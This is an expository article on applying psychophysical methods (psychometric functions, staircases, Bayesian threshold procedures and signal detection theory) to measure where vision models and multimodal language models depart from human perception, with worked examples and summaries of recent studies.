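# Psychophysical methods for mapping where machine vision departs from human perception

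## What is psychophysics, and why apply it to machine vision?

Psychophysics measures how an observer's responses depend on the physical properties of a stimulus. An experimenter changes one property in controlled steps, such as the contrast of a letter against its background, and records how often the observer answers correctly at each step. Vision scientists developed the method on people and animals. Over the past decade, researchers have also applied it to image classifiers, game-playing agents and, most recently, multimodal models, which are language models that also take images or video and answer in words.

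The case for doing so starts from what an average leaves out. Suppose two observers each answer a two-option question about 1,000 pictures, 200 at each of five contrast levels, and score as follows:

| Contrast | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 98% | 98% | 98% | 52% | 50% | 79.2% |
| Observer B | 94% | 88% | 80% | 71% | 63% | 79.2% |

The two observers have the same benchmark score. Observer A is almost perfect down to 20% contrast but performs at about chance at 10%. Observer B loses a little accuracy at each step but is still above chance at the lowest contrast. Someone choosing between them for a camera that works at dusk needs to see the accuracy at each contrast, but a leaderboard shows only the benchmark score.

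Real models show a similar effect. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) compares three vision-language configurations of different size and numerical precision, with overall accuracies between 0.88 and 0.94. In severe low light, the two with 2 billion parameters fell to 0.59 and 0.60, while the one with 7 billion scored 0.80. Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, described the same effect between people and machines. Both performed at ceiling on a face-detection data set, but their response curves differed clearly once the experimenters degraded the images.

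### The psychometric function

One presentation of a stimulus, followed by one answer, is a trial. The observer is whoever or whatever answers, a person or a model. After enough trials at enough stimulus levels the experimenter can draw the psychometric function, the curve that relates stimulus strength to the probability of a given response, usually a correct one or a "yes". The threshold is the stimulus strength at which this curve reaches a chosen level, such as 75% correct. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give the general form, here with g and l in place of their Greek letters:

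ψ(x) = g + (1 − g − l)F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and ψ(x) is the probability of the response. F(x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and represents the part of performance that depends on seeing. The guess rate g is the response rate when there is nothing to see. The lapse rate l is the share of trials on which the observer errs regardless of stimulus strength, so the curve levels off at 1 − l. The factor (1 − g − l) scales F to fit between g and 1 − l.

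A common choice for F is the Weibull function, F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/a)^b), where a sets the position of the curve and b its steepness. In a two-option task with g = 0.5, l = 0.02 and a = 10% contrast, an observer with b = 3 is right 56% of the time at 5% contrast, 80% at 10% and 98% at 20%. For an observer with b = 1, the figures are 69%, 80% and 92%. Both have the same threshold if the experimenter defines it as 80% correct, but the observer with b = 3 has a steeper slope, so their accuracy falls more abruptly as contrast decreases.

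Leaving out the lapse rate, l, can distort the fitted slope. Wichmann and Hill work through a two-option experiment of six blocks with about 50 trials each, in which the observer has a perfect score in the easiest block until a blink on the last trial leads to a wrong guess. If l is fixed at 0, that single error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because a curve with its ceiling at 1 can accommodate a miss on an easy trial only by becoming shallower. If l may vary, the fit assigns it 0.014 and the slope is 1.062. They cap l at 0.06, and suggest that an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or may have to be replaced. A model's refusal, or a reply that matches none of the options, would distort the curve in the same way.

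### Yes/no and forced-choice tasks

The floor depends on the task. In a forced-choice task, the observer must pick which of several stimuli or options holds the target, so blind guessing among m options succeeds 1/m of the time. This is why accuracy on a multiple-choice test doesn't fall to zero as images get worse. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models to predict their own decline under blur and occlusion. Most predicted too large a drop, often to zero, but their accuracy fell only to the guessing level.

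Even a chance level of 1/m assumes that the observer guesses equally among the m options. In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) gave models five lettered options, two of which were never correct. A model that guesses among all five gets 20%, and one that never picks those two gets 33.3%. The seven models they tested, all since superseded, scored between 12% and 33.3% on the easiest images.

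In a yes/no task the observer says whether a target is present in a single stimulus, and the curve usually plots the share of "yes" answers instead of the share of correct ones. The curve's floor is then the false-alarm rate, the share of "yes" answers when the target is absent, which no design fixes in advance. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* sets it to 0 for its simulations. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* lets it range up to 0.05 in an eye test where participants report whether they saw a light. Models can fall far outside that range. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed the image and still asked its 300 yes/no questions. Several models answered "no" every time and scored 50% accuracy, and another answered "yes" on 36% of trials and also scored 50%.

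So a "yes" depends both on what the observer sees and on its criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before saying yes. An experiment by Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, shows the difficulty. They showed models patches of filtered noise at contrasts from 0 to 0.8, asked in 25 different wordings whether there was a pattern, and defined the threshold as the contrast at which "yes" reached 50%. Their formula has neither g nor l, so the curve must be zero at zero contrast, even if a model says "yes" to a blank patch. The estimates also changed with the wording, considerably for some models. Since the wording doesn't change the picture, part of such a threshold probably reflects how the model gets from evidence to a "yes".

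Forced choice reduces this problem because the observer has to choose something on every trial. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of images for contrast, colorfulness and overall preference. No model matched human judgments on all three, though agreement generally improved as the differences between the images grew. Forced choice also works when there is no correct answer. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), researchers blended duck and rabbit in five proportions and fitted curves to the share of "rabbit" answers, using the same software for 19 people and eight image classifiers. The curve's midpoint measures bias toward one animal, and its slope measures how finely the observer tells the blends apart.

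### What happens between the picture and the answer

A psychometric function relates stimuli to an observer's answers without describing the steps in between. Engineers know those steps for a video-language model, a multimodal model that takes sampled video frames as input. *PCA* (2026), a paper on making such models faster, describes the usual sequence. Software samples frames at a fixed rate. A vision encoder, a neural network that processes images, turns each frame into a set of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector then converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this part a connector in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the question and writes the answer. A still image goes through the same steps without the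 sampling.

Information can be lost at each of them. The model never receives what happens between two sampled frames, so at one frame per second, a flash that lasts a fifth of a second has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a frame. Developers accept this because, as *HAS* (2026) explains, encoding every frame of a video would quickly exceed the amount of input a language model can hold. They also accept it for speed, since halving the frame rate doubles the speed of response according to the formula in *PCA*.

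Resizing can undo an experiment without the experimenter noticing. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) includes three models that receive every image at a fixed 336 or 224 pixels. If the experimenter adds blur or noise to the full-size picture, most of it disappears when the software shrinks the image, so the model receives nearly the same image at every level of degradation. A flat curve from such a test therefore provides little evidence about robustness. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the level of degradation at the model's input size.

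Zhou and colleagues list further risks inside the encoder. Cutting an image into patches can break up its overall layout, discarding some of the vectors to save computation can remove fine detail, and training an encoder to match images with captions may teach it to drop whatever rarely appears in captions. The projector can lose information too. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) reports that temporal order is present in the encoder but often fails to transfer to the language model. The readout, the step at which a model turns its internal representation into an answer, can also fail. In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a simple classifier could recover an object's direction of motion from the projector's output with 96.5% accuracy, though the models failed to give it in their answers. A high threshold in the answers therefore doesn't show whether the encoder missed the stimulus or the language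 model failed to use it.

### How the methods came to machines

In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) proposed replacing summary accuracy with item-response curves, which plot accuracy against the amount of a single degradation. They argued that photographs from the web come without a full record of the conditions that produced them, so nobody can tell which condition made a network fail. They started from a network's "preferred view" of each object, the image that drew its strongest correct response, and degraded natural photographs in 200 steps of blur, noise, occlusion, brightness, contrast or sharpness. They also rendered objects in 3D to control angle and size.

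The five networks that RichardWebster and colleagues tested are long obsolete, but the curves revealed failures that an average would have hidden. In a two-option matching task, shrinking a rendered object to 20% of its size reduced every network's accuracy to about 60% or lower, although the object's structure was still clearly visible. All five curves followed the same trends, so the researchers suspected the shared training data more than the architectures.

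Their comparison with people was limited. Each of 24 participants did five trials per condition and saw each sample image for 50 milliseconds. Each condition used a single level of degradation, so the results can't show how human performance changes as degradation increases. People did better than the networks in most conditions, but the networks did better when contrast decreased and when brightness increased. The short exposure may account for some of the networks' advantage.

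Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018), in *Psychlab*, went further and built a psychology laboratory inside a video game at DeepMind. The artificial agent stands in front of a virtual monitor and answers by looking at one thing or another, and a person can take the same test with a mouse. A staircase procedure makes the task harder or easier depending on recent answers. Leibo and colleagues argued that thresholds are useful in practice because they are in the units of the stimulus. If a job requires telling apart shapes of a certain size, you can judge whether an agent is a candidate from its acuity, but not from its average game reward.

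An agent called UNREAL, whose input was 84 × 84 pixels, had to report the orientation of the gap in a ring as the ring became smaller or fainter. UNREAL needed larger rings than a human observer did, even when the human also worked at 84 × 84 pixels, so the image contained detail that the agent failed to use. The agent was also worse than the human at moderate contrasts, but better at the lowest contrasts. On Glass patterns, which are fields of dots whose pairing creates an impression of circles, the agent and the human had about the same threshold. Both also failed when each pair combined a black dot with a white one.

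Further tests showed that UNREAL learned faster about large targets than about small ones, so the team enlarged the center of the agent's view, roughly imitating the human eye. Its performance improved on all eight of the laser-tag games they tried. However, the only human tested was an expert observer who was one of the authors. The agent had also learned each task through long training by reward, while the person needed only to understand it. The contrast result is preliminary, and establishing it would require testing more people.

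### Three kinds of departure

A model is less sensitive than people when it needs a stronger stimulus to reach the same level of performance, as UNREAL did with small rings, and more sensitive when a weaker one is enough. Either label holds only for a particular stimulus and range. UNREAL's curve crossed the human one within a single experiment, and the multimodal models that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested were mostly less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, while some were more sensitive to fine ones.

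The remaining possibility is that the model and the person are equally accurate but reach their answers differently. DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab* gives an example from response times. When people look for a pink bar among bars of various shapes and colors, each additional bar adds about 50 milliseconds to their response time. The agent could also do the task, but additional bars didn't slow it down.

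For anyone who relies on the answers, a difference in errors matters more than one in timing. Suppose a person and a model each get 90 of 100 images right. They might miss the same ten images or have no misses in common; if their errors were unrelated, they would share about one. Their accuracy is the same in each case, and even two observers with identical psychometric functions could differ in this way. The difference shows up only when their answers are compared image by image, using a measure such as error consistency, which is the degree to which two observers are right and wrong on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A person who reviews the model's answers can catch all ten of its errors if the two have no misses in common, but will catch none if their misses coincide.

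## How does a staircase find a threshold, and does it work on a model?

Measuring a full psychometric function may take more than 100 trials at each of at least five stimulus levels, or over 500 in all, according to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, a guide to testing young listeners. A staircase needs far fewer because it estimates only one point on the curve, the threshold. It makes the stimulus weaker after correct answers and stronger after errors, so most trials fall near the threshold.

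A staircase reduces the number of trials needed, which helps when testing people because they get tired and bored. This matters less for models. A staircase also relies on assumptions about the observer that a model may not meet.

### Where a staircase settles

The simplest staircase moves one step down after a correct answer and one equal step up after an error. It drifts down at stimulus levels where the observer is correct more than half the time and up where they are correct less than half the time, so it settles around the level that gives 50% correct. That suits a yes/no detection task, but in a two-option forced choice, 50% correct is only the guessing level. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2026) points out this flaw in an earlier study of how well people notice changes in a car's acceleration.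 That study's thresholds may lie below the level at which drivers can reliably tell the difference.

In 1971 Levitt described a solution, which is to require more correct answers before each step down. Under the two-down-one-up rule, the stimulus gets weaker after two correct answers in a row and stronger after any error. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a paper on a software toolbox for hearing tests, gives the derivation. Two correct answers in a row have probability p². A step up follows either an immediate error, with probability 1 − p, or a correct answer and then an error, with probability p(1 − p). Together these come to 1 − p². The staircase is in balance where steps down and steps up are equally likely:

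p² = 1 − p², so p² = 0.5 and p = 0.707

The two-down-one-up rule therefore converges on 70.7% correct. If a step down requires three correct answers in a row, the staircase converges where p³ = 0.5, or 79.4% correct.

A weighted staircase reaches other targets by using different sizes for steps up and steps down. The stimulus goes up by U after each wrong answer and down by D after each correct one. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the expected change in the stimulus is U(1 − p) − Dp, which is zero when U/D = p/(1 − p). For a target of 75% correct, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the step up must be three times the step down. Lilljebjörn and colleagues made the step up twice as large, which gives a target of 67%.

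### A run of 20 trials

In a random-dot motion task, for example, the experimenter shows a field of dots in which some move together, left or right, while the others jump to random positions. Coherence is the probability that a dot joins the common motion from one frame to the next. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) used seven fixed coherence levels between 0% and 100% to train artificial agents. A staircase would instead choose each level based on the previous answer.

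The following run is invented. Coherence starts at 24%, falls 2 percentage points after each correct answer and rises 6 after each error, so the target is 75% correct.

| Trials | Coherence shown (%) | Answers | Reversals at (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 24, 22, 20, 18, 16, 14, 12, 10 | seven correct, then an error | 10 |
| 9–11 | 16, 14, 12 | two correct, then an error | 16, 12 |
| 12–17 | 18, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8 | five correct, then an error | 18, 8 |
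| 18–20 | 14, 12, 10 | two correct, then an error | 14, 10 |

A reversal is a change in the direction of the run. The first reversal ends the initial descent and depends partly on where the run began, so the experimenter drops it and averages the other six. The estimated threshold is their mean, (16 + 12 + 18 + 8 + 14 + 10)/6 = 13% coherence. From trial 9 onward the observer made three errors in twelve trials, which matches the target of 75% correct.

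An observer that couldn't see the motion at all would guess. Half of its answers would raise the coherence by 6 points and half would lower it by 2, so the run would climb by an average of 2 points per trial and reach about 64% after 20 trials. The experimenter shouldn't report a threshold from a run that climbs steadily like this.

Twenty trials can be too few even for an observer who can see the stimulus, as Lilljebjörn and colleagues concluded after giving drivers 20 trials in each of three simulator settings. One driver's smallest noticeable difference was measured as 3.9%, 7.4% and 24% in the three settings, although the study found no significant difference between the settings overall. They also cite García-Pérez's finding that the starting level strongly biases runs with fewer than 20 reversals, and the example above has seven. If it had started at 60% coherence, the observer would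 have needed 18 correct answers just to get down to 24%.

One remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them. In *Preferred auditory temporal processing regimes and auditory-motor synchronization*, the experimenters halved the step after six reversals and again after twelve. Using more reversals also helps, but the number varies in practice. *Defining a clinical protocol using a computerized central visual processing battery* says that reliable laboratory thresholds typically use around eleven reversals, and describes a faster clinical version with four.

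Staircase runs don't always converge. *The Influence of Interior Noise on Just-Noticeable Speed Differences* (2026) reports that 10 of 90 runs failed to converge when people judged a car's speed around 40 km/h, while all runs at 100 km/h converged. A run can also reach the end of the available range. Lilljebjörn and colleagues couldn't present differences below 4%, and one driver was usually right even at 4%, so that driver's staircase couldn't go back and forth across the threshold.

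They dealt with this by using the staircase only to place the trials and then fitting a psychometric function to all the answers. This hybrid method also lets the experimenter read off the 75% point even if the staircase targeted 67%.

The simplest way to check a threshold is to run new trials at that level. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* describes such a test with a target of 70% correct. People were right 84% of the time at thresholds from a classic staircase and 85% of the time at thresholds from constant stimuli, so both procedures had set the threshold too high. Only a modified staircase, labeled "bias-free", came close, at 71%. An experimenter can run this check on a model with several hundred new images and little effort.

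### Other ways to choose the stimuli

In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter fixes the levels in advance, shows each one many times in random order and fits a curve to the results. Staircases were meant to replace this method because it takes many trials. However, it yields the whole curve, and no stimulus depends on an earlier answer.

Bayesian procedures need fewer trials because they use every previous answer to choose the next stimulus. They begin with a prior, a probability for each possible threshold, and update it after each trial. Take an observer whose threshold could be 5%, 10% or 20% contrast, each equally likely at first. Assume the steeper curve from the previous section, in which an observer is right 56% of the time at half the threshold, 80% at the threshold and 98% at twice the threshold. The experimenter shows a stimulus at 10% contrast:

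| Possible threshold | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the trial | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability after a correct answer | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Probability after an error | 3% | 30% | 67% |

These figures come from multiplying each prior probability by the chance of the answer under that threshold, then rescaling the products to add up to 100%. An error changes the probabilities much more than a correct answer does, because a correct answer could have been a guess.

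QUEST, which Watson and Pelli introduced in 1983, places the next trial at the most probable threshold. Best PEST works similarly, refitting a curve of fixed slope after each answer. Both can be quick. In *Multisensory Integration and Sensory Substitution Across Vision, Audition, and Haptics* (2025), QUEST gave stable thresholds after 30 trials, although a staircase had already given it a good prior.

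Newer procedures choose the stimulus expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Psi considers uncertainty about the threshold and slope together, while psi-marginal considers only the threshold. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated these and other procedures with 60 to 120 trials on a depth-perception task. With 120 trials, psi-marginal's estimates were 3.6 times more precise than those from constant stimuli. The comparison somewhat disadvantages constant stimuli, because the nine levels ranged from 1 to 3,000 seconds of arc and few could fall near any one threshold. Chopin and colleagues note that a typical experiment would concentrate its levels around the likely threshold and repeat them more often.

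All these methods become harder to use when several properties vary at once. With five levels each of contrast, size and speed, the method of constant stimuli would need 125 combinations, or 12,500 trials at 100 per combination. QUEST+ extends the Bayesian approach to several parameters and to tasks with more than two possible answers. According to *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026), it picks the stimulus with the greatest expected information gain about all the parameters, calculated over a grid of candidate values. This limits the method because the grid grows quickly as parameters are added. With twenty values per parameter, four parameters make 160,000 combinations and six make 64 million.

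QUEST+ also chooses stimuli for what they reveal about all the parameters together, which may not be the best choice for the parameter the experimenter needs. *ALINE* (2025) found that QUEST+ estimated the guess and lapse rates less well than psi-marginal did, because the threshold and slope dominated its choice of stimuli. The lapse rate may be one of the things an experimenter most wants to know about a model that sometimes refuses or fails to follow the answer format.

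Gaussian-process methods avoid both the grid and the need to specify the curve's shape. They assume only that similar stimuli have similar probabilities of a correct answer, and a kernel function defines what counts as similar. In *NEST*, Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024) argue that choosing the right kernel is difficult and greatly affects accuracy. Their procedure replaces the kernel with a small neural network that learns the curve and retrains after every answer. At first it picks about half of its stimuli at random, then it gradually shifts to those expected to give the most information. In tests on human vision, it needed significantly fewer trials than earlier studies to reach comparable accuracy.

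### Does a model meet the assumptions?

A staircase requires performance to rise steadily with stimulus strength, at least over the range it covers. If accuracy instead climbs to a peak and then falls, the curve crosses 75% twice. On the falling side, an error makes the staircase raise the stimulus strength, which makes the next error more likely, so the run keeps moving away from the threshold.

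Chopin and colleagues found that other methods fail here too. When they simulated observers whose accuracy rose and fell but fitted a curve that could only rise, every method, including constant stimuli, overestimated the threshold, with a median bias above 4,000%. When the fitted curve was allowed to fall, the median bias was below 5% for all methods. With constant stimuli, an experimenter can at least see the drop in the raw data and choose a different curve, whereas a staircase may never reach the levels where the drop occurs.

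The evidence on models is mixed. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested the open model Qwen 2.5 7B on judgments of contrast, size and shape, and its choices followed smooth, steadily rising curves in all three. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, found an exception inside the vision encoders of several models. When they changed an image's contrast, the encoded version at distortion level 10 was closer to the original than the one at level 5. The difference was about half a percent, so it may not affect any answers. Speed is more likely to cause trouble, because a video-language model might track a slow object but miss a fast one that crosses the scene between two sampled frames.

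A staircase also needs answers that vary from trial to trial. Noise in the nervous system can make a person answer differently when shown the same faint stimulus twice. As Kumaran and colleagues explain, a deterministic model performs the same computation each time it is given the same image, so its answer never changes. Showing it one image a hundred times therefore provides no more information than showing it once.

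A staircase can hide this problem. Suppose that, in the run above, the experimenter has made only one video for each level of coherence, and the model is right on every video from 12% upward and wrong on the one at 10%. The run goes down to 10%, jumps to 16%, and then repeats the sequence 16, 14, 12, 10 indefinitely. The model is right on three trials out of four, the reversals alternate between 10% and 16%, and the estimate is 13% again. This estimate reflects only the model's error on one particular video, even though the regular reversals make it look like an exceptionally reliable threshold.

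The two-down-one-up rule fails in a different way if the experimenter shows the same image for both trials at a level. The model's second answer always repeats its first, so the probability of a step down is p, the probability of one correct answer, instead of p². The staircase then settles at 50% correct, which is chance level in a two-option task.

The solution is to draw a new stimulus for every trial. Kumaran and colleagues kept the strength of the evidence constant while randomizing irrelevant details, such as the exact arrangement of the elements in the image. Random-dot experiments with people and monkeys already use new dots on each trial. The variation between images then plays the role that noise plays in a person. Kumaran and colleagues found support for this in the model's logits, the scores it assigns to the possible answers before picking one. Among images with equally strong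 evidence, the model was more often right when the gap between the scores was larger. An experimenter who can read the logits therefore gets a graded measurement from each trial as well as a right or wrong answer.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, would also make answers vary, but that randomness enters at the last step and reveals little about what the model can see. Some models' answers vary without this change. In *Psychovisual Experimentation Using mLLMs as Observers*, Jenkin, Pillai and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded, to compare pairs of images for sharpness and noise. To their surprise, its judgments of individual pairs were probabilistic. An experimenter can measure this variation by sending a sample of images twice before the main test.

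Earlier trials can influence later ones if they remain in the model's context. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) fitted several accounts of how language models estimate a series of quantities. Some of the answers, including GPT-5 Mini's in one text-based condition, were best explained by the model combining each new stimulus with an expectation built up over previous trials. The influence of earlier trials matters more for a staircase than for constant stimuli, whose random order spreads such effects across all levels. A staircase also reveals the model's mistakes, because the stimulus gets stronger only after a wrong answer. Running each trial in a separate conversation removes both problems.

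The wording of the question can move a threshold, as Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found with contrast, and so can other settings. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models on eye-chart symbols in a fast and a slower "thinking" mode. It used two prompts that differed only in whether they included a rule for working out a symbol's direction, so the rule's effect could be measured. If the wording changed partway through a staircase, its effect would be mixed up with that of the stimulus. Each combination of model, prompt and mode should therefore have its own staircase, as if it were a separate observer.

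### When is a staircase still worth using?

For most tests of models, constant stimuli are the safer choice. They reveal a curve that falls, they don't depend on the order of trials, and the software can send all the trials at once, whereas a staircase has to wait for each answer. Eight levels with 200 new images each would require 1,600 answers and give the accuracy at each level to within about 3 percentage points (one standard error). By current standards, 1,600 answers is a small number. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) is based on 478,880 responses from models. Its software draws 25 illusions from a few parameters and a random seed, so changing the seed produces a new version of each.

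The number of trials per level matters. Chopin and colleagues simulated observers who answered at random and fitted a curve that could rise and fall. With only 7 to 13 trials at each level, constant stimuli produced a measurable threshold for more than half of these observers. Psi-marginal produced one for about 4% of them with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120. Before using constant stimuli on a model, an experimenter should confirm that the model's accuracy on the strongest stimulus is clearly above chance.

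A staircase is worth considering when each answer is slow or expensive, as with long videos or extended reasoning, or when a researcher has to enter every image by hand. It also helps when nobody knows where the threshold is, because a short staircase can find the approximate region and the experimenter can then place constant stimuli around it.

The other reason to use a staircase is that any comparison between a model and human observers needs human data, and people's time is scarce. In *MAME* (2025), people judged images that a neural network had generated, and a staircase controlled how much the images differed. The generated images didn't always match the intended steps exactly, so the researchers estimated each threshold both from a curve fitted using the actual values and from the mean of the last five reversals.

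### Staircases on networks, and what researchers use instead

A staircase can work well on a network under favorable conditions. In *Prediction of progressive lens performance from neural network simulations*, Leube, Lang and colleagues (2021) wanted to predict how well people would see through a new spectacle lens without testing it on patients. They trained a small network on Landolt rings, which opticians use to measure visual acuity. Each ring has a gap in one of eight positions, and the network had to report the position. The training images included blurred rings.

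They then ran Best PEST on the network as if it were a patient. The procedure assumed a guess rate of 0.125 and a lapse rate of 0.02. It narrowed the gap after correct answers, widened it after errors, and stopped after 30 trials. They repeated each run 10 times and averaged the results.

Leube and colleagues compared the network with measurements from 39 human eyes at several amounts of blur. The two differed by a nearly constant 0.20 on the logarithmic logMAR scale, a factor of about 1.6 in the size of the smallest visible detail. After the team subtracted this offset, the remaining differences were about as large as those between repeated eye tests on the same person. The network could therefore predict how acuity changes with blur, but the researchers needed human data to correct its absolute level.

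The task met the assumptions unusually well. A larger gap is easier to see, the network had no memory of earlier trials, and there was no prompt. Variation between runs presumably came from the random position of the gap, since the network was deterministic. Each amount of blur took ten runs of 30 trials. Those 300 trials would have been enough to test ten fixed gap sizes 30 times each, so the staircase saved few trials.

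Studies that run staircases on multimodal models appear to be very rare in the 2025 and 2026 literature. In *Dynamic Computerized Tumbling-E Testing for Temporal Reliability of Human Sequential Perceptual Decisions*, Sandhu and Hu (2026) collected staircase data from 21 people as a baseline for comparison with AI, using a letter E that points in one of four directions. They have published only the human results, leaving the AI runs out of the data set, and their record of which answers were correct was unusable.

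The steps don't support Sandhu and Hu's interpretation of the shrinking letters as convergence on a threshold. Of 1,077 changes between trials, 89.2% made the letter smaller and only 0.6% made it larger. A staircase that has reached its threshold must regularly step back up to larger letters. Steps up and down should be about equally common under the two-down-one-up rule, and a quarter of the steps should go up under the weighted rule for 75% correct. Most of these runs probably ended while the letters were still easy to read.

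Studies of multimodal models mostly use fixed sets of stimuli instead. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 160 contrast levels, and Kumaran and colleagues varied stimulus strength from ambiguous to easy. Some researchers measure how a model judges stimuli it can easily see, rather than looking for the threshold where it stops seeing them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, fit the formula ψ = kI^α to GPT-5.5's numerical estimates of quantities such as the length of a line. In the formula, I is the true quantity, ψ is the model's estimate, k is a constant, and the exponent α describes how the estimates grow as the quantity increases. For line length, α was close to 1, as it is for people, so a line twice as long received an estimate about twice as large.

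Chen and colleagues came closest to a staircase. They showed 20 models an original image next to increasingly distorted versions and looked for the first version that the model recognized as different. Because the answers were unstable, a level counted only if the model also reported a difference at the next two levels and a separate language model found that its explanation agreed with its answer. Unlike a staircase, the search only increases the distortion, and it stops at the first level that passes these checks.

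Every pair in this search contains a real difference, so a model that always answers "yes" would pass at the first level and appear to have the sharpest vision. In a preliminary test by Chen and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in contrast for 75% of pairs in the mildest range of distortion, where people noticed nothing. Two larger models from the same family reported none. The small model may have been very sensitive, or it may just have tended to answer "yes". To find out, the researchers would have needed to include pairs of identical images and count the false alarms.

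## How does signal detection analysis separate what a model sees from how it tends to answer?

The small model that Chen and colleagues tested reported a difference in 75% of slightly distorted pairs. If it had also reported one in 75% of identical pairs, its answers would have carried no information about the distortion. If it had done so in only 5%, it would have detected something that people missed. Signal detection theory uses the rates for distorted and identical pairs to measure sensitivity (d'), which is how well an observer tells signal from noise, separately from the criterion (c), which is the observer's tendency to say yes.

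### Two distributions and a cut-off

The theory assumes that the amount of evidence the observer gets varies from trial to trial. When the target is absent (a noise trial), the evidence follows a normal distribution. When the target is present (a signal trial), it follows another normal distribution with a higher mean. The observer says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a cut-off.

In the equal-variance model, both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and d' is the distance between their means. If zero lies halfway between the means and the cut-off is at c, the probabilities of a "yes" are, as in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026):

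P(yes | signal) = Φ(d'/2 − c)

P(yes | noise) = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The probability of a "yes" on signal trials is the hit rate, H, and on noise trials it is the false-alarm rate, F. If z is the inverse of Φ, then z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Solving for the two unknowns gives:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

When c is 0, the cut-off is halfway between the two means. The observer says "yes" on weaker evidence when c is negative and needs stronger evidence when c is positive.

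Suppose two observers each judge a set of images, half of which contain a target:

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 1.99 | 0 |
| Observer B | 0.98 | 0.50 | 74% | 2.05 | −1.03 |

For observer B, z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.50) is 0, so d' is 2.05 and c is −1.03. B looks worse than A but distinguishes images with a target from those without one equally well. Its cut-off is in the middle of the noise distribution, so it answers "yes" to half of the images without a target. If c were 0, B would be right about 85% of the time. B's slightly higher d' means little, because with 100 images of each kind the standard error of d' would be about 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B.

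### The ROC curve and forced choice

If observer B's cut-off required more evidence, its hits and false alarms would both fall. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. When d' is 2, a strict cut-off might give 50% hits and 2% false alarms, a neutral one 84% and 16%, and a lenient one 98% and 50%. A and B are at different points on almost the same curve.

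The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen signal trial produces more evidence than a randomly chosen noise trial. It is 0.5 for an observer who cannot tell signal from noise and 0.92 when d' is 2.

A two-alternative forced choice measures the same probability directly. The observer gets one stimulus with the target and one without, and picks the one with more evidence of the target. The difference in evidence between the two has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so an unbiased observer is right with probability Φ(d'/√2). When d' is 2, that is 92%, compared with at most 84% in a yes/no task with equal numbers of signal and noise trials. A person who scores 92% in forced choice may therefore see no better than a model that scores 84% in a yes/no task. Thresholds also differ, since 75% correct corresponds to a d' of 0.95 in forced choice and 1.35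 in an unbiased yes/no task.

### When the distributions have different widths

Signal trials may produce more variable evidence than noise trials, for instance when an image set includes both obvious and barely visible targets. The equal-variance formula then gives a different d' for each cut-off. Suppose the noise distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the signal distribution has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67. The formula gives a d' of 1.2 with a cut-off at 0, 1.6 at 1, and 2.0 at 2, although the observer's vision is the same throughout.

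Experimenters can check for this by plotting z(H) against z(F) for several cut-offs. If both distributions are normal, the points form a straight line, whose slope s is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal. A slope of 1 supports the equal-variance model. For other slopes, a common measure of sensitivity is:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(F))

The slope can change the comparison between A and B. If it were 0.6 for both, d_a would be 1.93 for A and 2.49 for B, so B would be considerably more sensitive. The experimenter can't estimate the slope from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and so needs several cut-offs or graded answers.

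### Does the theory fit language models?

Three studies from 2026 bear on whether language models behave as signal detection theory requires. All three used only text, so they test how models turn evidence into answers but not how well the models see.

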